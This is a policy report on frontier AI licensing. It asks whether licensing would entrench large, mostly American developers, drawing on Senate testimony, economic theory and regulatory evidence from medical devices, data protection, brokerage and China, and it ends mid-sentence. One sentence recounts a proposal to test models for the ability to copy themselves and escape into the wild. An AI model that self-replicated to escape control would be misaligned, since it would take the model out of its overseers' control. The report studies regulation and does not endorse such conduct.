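# Frontier AI licensing and the concentration of power in US firms

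## What is the objection, and what would a licence require?

Frontier AI licensing would require developers of the most capable AI models to get permission from a public authority before they train, release or export a model. Supporters want the state to examine a dangerous model before it reaches the public, since a penalty afterwards may come too late. Critics who raise the centralisation objection argue that licensing would entrench the few firms able to meet its conditions. They add that, because most of those firms are American, it would also shift power toward the United States.

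The debate is mainly about a possible rule. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. One draft then in circulation, written by Anthropic, would let the government block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the United States has ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

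### Frontier models and licences

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative definition of this kind, in which frontier systems are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which the 2024 paper treats as the main source on the subject, defines the term by danger instead. It describes frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon.

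The two definitions can classify a very capable model differently if it turns out to be harmless. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that theirs was too imprecise for a statute, since a developer needs to know before training whether a rule applies. One proxy they considered was training compute, the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model, and they gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. A developer can calculate this figure in advance, and because compute is expensive, it roughly tracks the ability to pay for compliance. But algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute yields a more capable model each year.

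A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler says a licence both shuts out everyone who lacks it and places duties on whoever holds it. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. One of his examples is an English act of 1552 that required licences for alehouses to control "abuses and disorders". Supporters of AI licensing mostly want the duties, while the centralisation objection is to the exclusion that comes with them.

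### The forms of regulation, in order of strength

Governments have several weaker tools. The table ranks them by how much they let a regulator prevent and shows the step at which each could stop a firm.

| Form | What the developer must do | Where it can stop a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | Publish or report safety information | Nowhere in advance |
| Registration | Tell an authority who it is and what it is training | Nowhere, so long as it files |
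| Audit | Open its systems and practices to an outside examiner | Nowhere, unless the law makes a passed audit a condition of release |
| Approval of each model | Show that the model meets a standard before a stated step | At that step: usually release, but possibly training, internal use or export |
| Licence of the developer | Qualify as an organisation, and go on qualifying | At every step the licence covers, up to all four |

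American states have so far passed the kinds of rules near the top of this table, which are the weakest. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An audit examines the firm more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and verification of its safety claims, both based on secure access to non-public information. But a developer that does badly in an audit can still release its system if no law attaches a consequence to the result.

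Fines and orders can supply that consequence. Anderljung and colleagues describe a supervisory authority that could name offenders, fine them and, in egregious cases, deny them access to the market. Losing market access can hurt a firm as badly as losing a licence. But under supervision a developer may proceed until the authority finds a breach, whereas under a licence it must wait until the authority agrees. For a start-up without the money to wait, that difference will matter more than the size of any fine.

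Approval regulation applies the waiting rule to each product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes it as a government framework of licensing and certification that clears a product for development, production and marketing, and uses the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models. These regimes require approval at different stages. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine, while the builder of a nuclear reactor needs one permit to construct it and another to operate it.

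Anderljung and colleagues considered licences both to deploy AI models and to develop them. Like the rule for medicines, a licence to deploy would require the developer to meet a set of safety standards before wide release. A licence to develop would apply earlier, and might require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They considered the earlier licence because thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers also use models internally and try them out on paid testers. Developers may also build some models that they never mean to release widely, which a rule that applies only at release would not cover.

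The strongest form of licensing applies to the organisation itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests that access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part. Such a licence can also cover export, but a government can instead require a permit for export alone and leave domestic release unrestricted.

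Whether a regulator approves models or licenses developers affects competition. A newcomer with one well-tested model can in principle win approval for it, but may struggle to get a developer licence, because the regulator judges the organisation and a newcomer has little record to show. However, developers bear the costs of approval again with every model. A stronger form of licensing therefore does not necessarily favour established firms more.

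### Where the objection comes from

The proposal became prominent on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. "Effort" could mean a project or a company, so it was unclear which the agency would license. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild, which it would have to pass before deployment. His third request was for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

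Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant the licence for the more powerful systems he expected on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for models with the capabilities of 2023. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which systems needed a licence, but that he would prefer a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He also said that smaller companies, open-source projects and independent researchers should fall under a lighter framework. He repeated this to Senator Peter Welch and warned against a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not.

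That carve-out answers part of the objection, because it protects developers who stay below the threshold. But incumbents have most reason to fear an entrant that is about to cross it, and under Altman's plan that firm would face the full licensing regime just as it became a serious competitor.

At the hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, supported a licensing agency and wanted a safety review like the one for medicines before any system reached 100 million people. But he also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they regulate, and of requirements so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, spoke of rules that let big firms grow bigger and exclude competitors. Senator Josh Hawley thought the industry would probably capture the agency, and suggested letting injured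 people sue the companies instead. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that relatively few providers would be able to build leading models in any case. He said this had dangers but also benefits, because a regulator would have fewer firms to watch.

Anderljung and colleagues published their paper two months later. It has 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. The group was more cautious than Altman had been before the Senate. They wrote that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and that it could be an excessive burden on the AI systems of 2023.

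They also identified three dangers of licensing. The first was that it could centralise power in the companies that hold licences. To offset this, they called for a power to identify and prevent abuses of market dominance, and for government support for wide access to low-risk, high-benefit systems. Elsewhere they suggested subsidies to limit compliance costs for smaller organisations. The second danger was government abuse, since narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes could misuse the power to stop a model. On this they mostly raised questions about where the authority should sit, what checks it needs, and how few powers would be enough. The third was regulatory capture, which they traced to the regulator's need for expertise held largely inside the regulated firms. Their remedies included consulting academics and civil society before acting, relying on independent experts,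 and imposing a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw.

Almost all of these safeguards lie outside the licence. Competition powers, subsidies and public access programmes each need their own statute or budget, and a legislature could easily pass the licence without the others. The paper therefore gives the objection considerable support, even though its authors favoured regulation.

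Wheeler drew the opposite conclusion in February 2024. He argued that licensing is impractical. People broadcast without permission even on scarce radio spectrum; while he was at the FCC, it shut down a pirate station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Capable AI models are free to download, so licensing the largest developers would leave much AI use unlicensed. He also argued that licensing is anti-competitive. The FCC administers more than three million licences, and in his experience the commercial ones created quasi-monopolies that turned their economic power into political power. Over time, broadcasters managed to weaken or remove the public duties attached to their licences.

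Wheeler ran a very large licensing system, so his view deserves weight, but his own essay shows a weakness in the analogy. A spectrum licence has to exclude rivals because two stations using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other, whereas a safety licence for AI could go to every developer that met the standard. His two arguments also conflict, because if free models are good substitutes for licensed ones, the licence gives its holders little protection. Both can be true only if the market splits, with large developers protected at the top and weaker open models spreading below, which is roughly how Wheeler describes it. He still supported regulation. He called Altman's proposal two-thirds right, and wanted standards for the effects of all AI systems and a new agency to enforce them.

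### The argument step by step

The objection in its full form, including the part about countries, runs as follows:

1. A licence costs incumbents (firms already established when the rule takes effect) less than it costs entrants.
2. The cost is large enough to change who competes.
3. The incumbents are mostly American.
4. Licensing therefore moves power to US firms.
5. States without such firms lose by it.

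Altman, Marcus and Wheeler were arguing about the first two premises. The dangers that Anderljung and colleagues list likewise concern companies, governments and the public, not a shift of power from one country to another. They name the United States and the United Kingdom as natural leaders in putting their ideas into practice. The claim that licensing would shift power towards the United States therefore needs separate support.

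Premise 2 is easy to overlook because premise 1 can be true without it. Suppose that training a frontier model costs $50 million and that compliance adds $2 million. The licence then prices out only developers who could raise $50 million but not $52 million. If compliance also means a year's delay, or if the regulator can refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety, many more drop out. The size of the effect depends on what the licence requires compared with what it already costs to develop a frontier model.

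Whether premise 4 follows depends on which developers can avoid the licence. Altman also told the Senate he worried that regulation might slow American industry to the point that China or another country made faster progress. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists a similar risk of prescriptive licensing, that development and adoption move to jurisdictions without it. If that happened, an American licence could entrench OpenAI against American start-ups and still weaken the United States against its rivals. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction may use, since few users will move abroad to get a different model and developers want to reach those users. Such a licence would bind foreign developers who wanted American customers, which makes premise 4 more plausible again.

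Premise 5 does not follow from premise 4 alone. A country with no frontier developer may lose bargaining power but still gain from safer models, if the licence does make them safer. It might also receive subsidised access. Anderljung and colleagues mention that leading countries could offer this to developing nations in return for help against proliferation, as has happened with nuclear technology. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Altman and Marcus both supported an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. It is unclear whether smaller states would have much say in such a body.

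### Three senses of concentration

"Power" in premise 4 can mean market share, influence over the rules, or control by one state. In Wheeler's account of broadcasting, market share led to influence over the rules, as licensees grew rich behind the barrier to entry and then used their position to loosen their obligations. But strengthening American firms does not necessarily strengthen Washington.

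A licence can also reduce a developer's power while increasing the government's. If a US agency could suspend a frontier developer's licence at any time, for customers at home and abroad, businesses that depend on the developer's models would start looking for other suppliers, and its market share would fall. The developer might also lose influence over the rules, because its need for the agency's continued goodwill would give it reason not to oppose the agency in public. The US government would gain the power to decide which American models anyone in the world may use. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman about a domestic version of this power, Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. The US government has already exerted such control without a general licensing law. CNA reports that in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend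 its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Someone who fears only the market power of OpenAI or Google might welcome that arrangement. The Kenyan or Portuguese government might not, because its hospitals and ministries would depend on the decisions of a foreign state as well as a foreign company. Anderljung and colleagues defend transferring power from firms to governments by arguing that governments are accountable to the public, but people in other countries who use the same models can't vote in American elections.

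## How can a licence favour firms that already have one?

A licence can burden some developers far more than others even when its requirements are the same for all. Four things can cause this: compliance costs that are as high for small firms as for large ones, delay, requirements modelled on what the leading firms already do, and uncertainty that deters investors from backing newcomers. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses frontier models, so most of the evidence on how much each of these matters comes from other industries.

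### Fixed costs

Much of the work of complying with a licence is the same for large and small firms. Both need lawyers, safety testers, secure storage for the model and staff to prepare the application. Suppose this costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. To recover the money from customers, the smaller firm would have to raise its prices by a fifth, while its large competitor would barely have to change its own.

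Measuring the cost against revenue can exaggerate the burden, though, because young AI firms are funded largely by investors. If the smaller firm in the example has raised $2 billion, then $10 million a year is half a percent of its funds. The burden also depends on how the regulator charges. A fee of 1% of revenue would burden both firms equally, but an identical testing bill would burden the smaller firm more.

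Medical devices give some idea of what approval can cost. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms. Their average cost of dealing with the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. The firms supplied these figures themselves, and firms that want lighter regulation have some reason to estimate high.

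### Delay

A developer waiting for permission still has to pay its staff and rent its computers. If a start-up spends $15 million a month (again an illustration), it spends $45 million during a three-month review and earns nothing from the new model. The firm with $20 billion of revenue has to wait too, but its older models keep bringing in money. It may even lose more in dollars. If the new model would have raised its revenue by 10%, a three-month wait costs it $500 million. But it can absorb that loss, while the start-up has to raise another $45 million from investors before it has a product to sell.

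Delay also leaves a firm less time to sell a model while it is still valuable. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models one by one, says that no lead in the industry lasts longer than a year. A newcomer whose model would have matched the leaders for six months loses half of that time if review takes three months.

Reviews may get faster as a regulator gains experience. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved more drugs. Faster reviews help later applicants more than early ones.

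### Requirements fitted to existing practice

A regulator new to a field has to learn from others what good practice looks like, and the leading firms have the most experience to draw on. In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, for a pilot programme called Pre-Cert. The programme was meant to develop a faster way of regulating digital health products, and it looked at the "culture of quality" of the company behind each product. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, a paper on the governance of medical AI, acknowledges that some small companies and non-profits took part, but objects that the group leaned toward large corporations even though small and medium-sized firms produce many of the innovations.

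Rules that grow out of such an exercise can be sensible and still suit the firms that helped develop them. For instance, an AI regulator might assume that each model comes from a single training run and ask for a risk assessment before it, because the leading developers train one large model at a time. An entrant that combined many small models would then have to rebuild its process or persuade the regulator that its method was as safe. Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that premature regulation can lock in early designs and entrench incumbents, and would rather leave new technology to the general law of contracts, injuries and fraud.

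Familiarity between a firm and its regulator also favours established firms, even when the rules are neutral. *Certified Safe* notes that firms which bring many products to a regulator are likely to get shorter approval times and a lighter burden of proof. All these advantages can arise without lobbying, which would add to them.

### Uncertainty and investors

An investor in an unlicensed developer takes on the risk that the regulator will refuse it a licence. Suppose a start-up needs $500 million and has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $3 billion to the investor. The expected return is $600 million, so the investment makes sense. A one-in-five chance that the regulator refuses the licence lowers the expected return to $480 million, and the investor declines. An incumbent can pay for its next model out of revenue, and its past dealings with the regulator help it guess the regulator's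 decision.

There is some evidence from agriculture that slow regulatory decisions deter investment. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* summarises research by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda on genetically modified crops, which concluded that businesses suspend further investment when decisions take longer than six years. The research also found that consistent, timely and science-based regulation did not cause undue uncertainty. This suggests that a strict licence with a clear deadline would deter fewer investors than a lenient one with an unpredictable outcome.

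Uncertainty about rules can also hold back large firms. In *Stuck in translation*, which collected the views of people working in digital health, some participants said that unclear rules had made pharmaceutical companies so careful that they left more of the field to start-ups. Many of the start-ups launched their products without contacting a regulator first, which they could not legally do if they needed a licence.

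### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, as economists have explained since the 1980s. Salop and Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can drive out competitors by raising their costs, without relying on predatory pricing, which means selling at low prices until they give up. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), they listed the advantages of this strategy: it is more credible than predatory pricing, it can work even if the rival stays in business, and it does not necessarily require market power of the classical kind.

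Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, trace the idea to a 1968 article by Oliver Williamson about a mining case in which the higher costs were higher wages. They describe Salop and Scheffman's model as one with a dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. To see its logic, suppose the dominant firm sells *x* units and a new rule raises its cost by *c* per unit. The rule also raises the competitors' costs, so they supply less and the market price rises by *m*. If the dominant firm still sells *x* units, its profit changes by *x*(*m* − *c*), so it gains whenever *m* is greater than *c*. For example, if the rule costs the dominant firm $1 per unit and its rivals $5, and the price rises by $3, the dominant firm earns $2 more per unit. Salop and Scheffman applied the idea to regulation in a 1984 paper with Warren Schwartz, *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*.

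The traditional theory fits licensing imperfectly. As Hviid and Olczak say, it concentrated on variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. A duty to monitor every query to a model would impose a variable cost. But the cost of obtaining a licence is mostly fixed, and a competitor that has paid it has no reason to charge more for the next unit. So a fixed cost helps the incumbent mainly if it is large enough to keep a competitor out or make it leave, which is premise 2 of the objection.

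### How a licence can help an entrant

A licence can also help lesser-known firms compete. Customers who cannot judge a product for themselves tend to buy from a name they know, but a licence shows that someone competent has examined the unknown firm's product. A hospital or bank that would otherwise reject an unfamiliar AI model might accept one that had passed the same review as the market leader's.

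Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this trade-off by comparing medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which requires less testing before sale. They modelled a market in which buyers gradually learn how good a new product is, and estimated the model from data on both regions. They found that without the information from testing, risk would severely inhibit the use of new devices. In their estimates, American policy maximised the total benefit to buyers and sellers, and the EU could have gained 20% by requiring more tests before sale. The results show that the demand created by testing can be large enough to justify its cost, but they cover the market as a whole, so they do not show whether new firms gained more than old ones.

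Approval can also protect a firm in court. Rogers notes that the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many claims under state law, in an industry where liability can cost firms up to 3.8% of revenue. This protection is probably worth more to large firms, because a small firm facing a ruinous judgment can go bankrupt instead of paying the full amount.

A voluntary certificate, like a licence, could help new firms by reassuring their customers, and it would not bar uncertified firms from the market. The need to reassure customers is therefore a better argument for testing than for requiring a licence.

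### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It does not require firms to get permission in advance, but it imposed costly duties on large and small firms alike, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue for violations. Economists have therefore used it to study how compliance affects competition.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement, hosting and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors on average. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration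 in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the others. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, vendor use fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25%.

Concentration rose whether or not a website asked its users for consent, which implies that the cause was the websites' own choice of vendor and not users refusing to share data with unfamiliar firms. The websites may have found the large vendors' products better, or thought they carried less legal risk. If legal risk was the reason, a public licence might have helped the small vendors by showing websites which of them were safe to use.

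By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels overall, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for over a decade, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show how much it would have grown without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could return to their old habits. A licensing authority that can stop a release would be harder to ignore. The study measures market structure but has no data on prices, so it can't show whether anyone paid more.

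The other well-known result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

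A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused the drop in apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that failed to meet a minimum technical standard, the first purge on that scale in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop in its total. Europe produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue.

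These objections seriously weaken the finding about exits. The finding about entry is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. Entry began to fall before the law took effect, which they attribute to developers anticipating it. But the GDPR covers any firm with users in the EU, so there were hardly any unaffected apps to compare with, and something else common to both stores could have caused the fall. The study also counts apps and includes little about who owned the survivors, so it is evidence that compliance costs deter entry but only indirect evidence that they favour large firms.

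### Evidence from medical devices

The FDA's system is much closer to a frontier AI licence, because a company may not sell most new medical devices of moderate or high risk without the agency's approval. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first firm to bring a new type of high-risk device to market with the firms that followed. The approval process took 7.2 months (34%) longer for the pioneers. By a rough calculation, that delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

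Published guidance affected how long a device took to get approved much more than its technical novelty, which had little effect. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which reports on a talk by Stern, says that after the FDA issued formal guidance on nine devices, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. So the delay seems to have come largely from confusion about which tests to run and how to judge them, which a regulator can fix.

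Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Stern (2014), an earlier conference version of the paper, covers approvals from 1977 to 2007. It found that the share of firms short of finance was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that waiting hurts poorer firms more. But it is a correlation, and a firm short of money may have other reasons to let someone else go first, such as the cost of persuading doctors to try an unfamiliar device.

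Rogers comes closer to isolating the effect of approval itself. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and full approval before sale. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and makers of Class I devices generally only have to register. Between 1980 and 2015 the agency moved some device types down a class, often after long and unpredictable delays. Rogers compared those types with similar ones that stayed in the same class.

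| Outcome | Moved from Class III to Class II | Moved from Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patent filings and FDA submissions up 140% to 315% | Modest rise in patent filings |
| Entry by firms new to the industry | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Entry by existing device makers | Up fivefold | No effect |
| Serious adverse events | No significant change | Fell |

Innovation increased most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience. Rogers concludes that knowledge of how to deal with the FDA stays inside the firms that have it, which gives experienced companies an advantage across all their products. The study is the strongest evidence for premise 1 among the sources discussed here, because it concerns real premarket review and has a comparison group. It also bears on premise 2, because the changes in entry are very large.

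Three things limit how far these estimates apply to AI. The FDA relaxed its rules for established devices whose weaknesses it already understood, while an AI licence would apply to the newest and least understood models. Rogers says the estimates do not cover radically new technology. Existing device makers also rushed into the device types that moved out of Class III, so strict approval had been keeping out both large and small firms. Finally, adding a barrier to a young market may have a different effect from removing one from a mature market.

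*The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, says that until recently the claim that delays caused by the EU's device rules reduce innovation rested mostly on manufacturers' own reports. One newer study it describes uses an economic model of how regulatory review uses up the life of a patent. The study estimates that giving makers of high-risk devices up to three years of extra protection would increase their development effort for the European market by about 13%.

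### Broker-dealers under FINRA

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for its customers or for itself. In the United States, nearly every broker-dealer that deals with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Some proposals for AI oversight use FINRA as their model. FINRA membership is more like a licence for the firm than an approval of each product.

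The number of FINRA member firms has been falling for a long time. InvestmentNews' *Number of brokerages, reps registered with Finra falls again* (2019) gives 4,067 firms in 2014 and 3,607 in 2018. By 2025 there were 3,184. FINRA (2026) reports that the number of small firms, those with up to 150 registered representatives, fell from 3,048 to 2,832 as the total fell by about 6%. The combined number of mid-size and large firms hardly changed. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* reports that the large firms' share of all representatives rose from 81.5% in 2021 to 83.7%, while the small firms' share fell from 10.4% to 9.2%.

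This looks like the pattern the fixed-cost argument predicts, but the figures do not establish that regulation caused it. FINRA names regulatory costs as one likely reason, alongside competitive pressure, economies of scale from technology, and succession planning. There is no similar group of American brokers outside FINRA to compare its members with.

Some details also fit the argument badly. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that over the five years from 2020, the number of large firms fell by about 10% and the number of small firms by 6%, while the number of mid-size firms grew by over 9%. There are few large firms, so a few mergers could explain their decline. In the same period, the number of registered investment advisers, who follow different rules, rose from about 13,500 to more than 15,000. Some broker-dealers may therefore have become advisers, perhaps partly to avoid FINRA oversight.

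Regulation Best Interest, which raised the standard of conduct for brokers who advise ordinary investors, offers a rough test of whether a new rule drives firms out. It took effect in 2020, and many people feared that it would shrink the industry. Valerie Mirko, a securities lawyer quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2026), describes what followed as a "mild contraction", from 3,394 firms in 2021 to 3,184 in 2025, a fall of 6% in four years. Between 2014 and 2018, before the rule existed, the number fell by 11%, so if the rule sped up the decline, something else must have slowed it by more.

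### China's filing system

China already requires something close to permission before release. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The procedure is officially called filing but works much like an approval. The company submits documents and test results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office examines them and tests the model, and then the national agency reviews the case. The service may open to the public only after the agency accepts the filing. Models that a company uses internally or for research are exempt.

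A technical standard from early 2024 sets out what the company has to show. For example, the company must test the model's output with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer. The standard mainly covers forbidden content, including political content, and the tests cost little compared with training a large model. Companies that only build an application on a model that has already passed can use a simpler registration with the provincial office.

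At the end of 2024, the agency counted 302 accepted services, 238 of which had joined the list that year, and 105 applications that had used the simpler route. The list had grown to 346 services by the end of March 2025 and has kept growing since.

These numbers make it hard to argue that the system reserved the market for a few giants. The services that opened in August 2023 were among the first to pass, and they included those of Baidu and ByteDance, two of the country's largest internet companies, but also those of the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was less than a year old. However, these start-ups had wealthy backers. The agency publishes only the services it accepts, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate, let alone count the developers who never applied. The simpler route may also steer small companies toward renting an approved model instead of training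 their own. That keeps the market for applications open, but it makes the small companies customers of the firms that have passed the full review.

### What carries over to frontier AI

A new competitor at the frontier already needs billions of dollars for chips, electricity and staff. Even the $75 million that firms reported for a high-risk medical device would be less than 4% of a $2 billion entry budget. The evidence about apps is therefore the least applicable here. A lawyer's bill might lead a developer to abandon a small app, but it will not stop a company that can afford tens of thousands of AI chips. *Certified Safe* similarly expects few small firms to come near the threshold for approval, and calls the burden on entrants a "shallow challenge" that subsidies and extra help from the regulator could solve.

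Subsidies help less with delay, which becomes more expensive as a developer grows. A challenger that spends $200 million a month would lose $600 million in a three-month review, and more than $1.4 billion in the additional 7.2 months that Stern found for pioneering devices. It would have to raise this money before investors knew whether the regulator would grant approval. *Certified Safe* itself calls the time and cost that approval adds for the industry a "deep challenge". A licence is more likely to change who competes at the frontier through delay and uncertainty than through fees.

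Stern's results also suggest that licensing might hurt the incumbents most at the start. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be the first to apply, so they would have to find out, slowly and at their own expense, which tests the regulator accepts. A later entrant with a similar model could follow the published guidance and get through faster. But if the regulator didn't publish its reasoning, the knowledge would stay with the firms that had already been through the process, as Rogers found in medical devices. An entrant with an unusual design would still have to work out for itself which tests the regulator accepts, however late it applied.

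Business customers are likely to do what the websites did in 2018 and prefer large suppliers when they are nervous about the law. A licensing scheme could counteract this if it certified small developers quickly, or make it worse if only the largest firms had a licence for the first year.

All of this assumes that a newcomer already has billions of dollars when it reaches the frontier, but a firm may instead start with smaller models, sell them, and use the income and reputation to raise money for larger ones. A $24 million bill or a ten-month wait could easily put such a firm out of business. The device makers that responded most strongly when the FDA relaxed its rules were also small and had little regulatory experience. Firms like these would need a licence early in their growth if the threshold were low, or if it stayed fixed while training became cheaper.

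## Are the large laboratories shaping the rules for themselves?

Someone has to decide the threshold for a licence, which tests a model must pass and how long a review may take. The largest developers have the most at stake in those decisions, know the most about the technology, and can afford to send people to explain it to lawmakers. If they use that position to shape the rules in their favour, the licence may be less of a burden to them than to anyone else, which would strengthen premise 1. Influence over the rules is also a form of power, whatever happens to market share.

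### Capture, corrupt and otherwise

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists before him had often explained it as the state's remedy for markets that fail the public. The state can give industries things they can't easily get for themselves, such as subsidies, help in fixing prices, and control over who may enter the market. Politicians get votes and money in return. One of his examples was occupational licensing.

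Industries tend to win contests over regulation because their gains are concentrated. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from ten million customers to five firms. Each firm gains $20 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each customer loses $10 and has little reason even to find out about the rule. Dickinson uses this argument to oppose laws written for a single technology, because he expects organised groups to shape them at the public's expense.

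Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines capture narrowly as the process by which a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency meant to control it, and broadly as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The broad sense includes lobbying for a weaker law as well as for a barrier to entry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to show both influence and harm, and most accusations about AI policy show only influence.

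Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who lack expertise and rely on the firms they mean to regulate to supply it. If an official copies a test designed by a company's engineer into a rule, the rule may favour that company even when both people are honest, and laws against corruption don't prevent this.

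In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. A summary on Longterm Wiki gives three reasons: the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few large firms hold much of the power. These conditions make officials dependent on the industry, but they help companies that want weak rules at least as much as those that want strict ones, since a lobbyist can use the same complexity to argue that a proposed test would never work.

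Groups other than the developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts pressure from teachers, lawyers, doctors, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. They could push a licensing agency to deny licenses to models that compete with them, which would hurt large and small developers alike.

### How the companies exert influence

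In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American, British and European think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers think the problem is, as an important channel of influence. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or publish their own safety policies in the hope that these become the default. Direct advocacy, from private meetings to dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Influence through academia came up in 10, as academics often rely on companies for money and computing power. The management of information came up in 9, as companies decide how much outsiders learn about their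 models.

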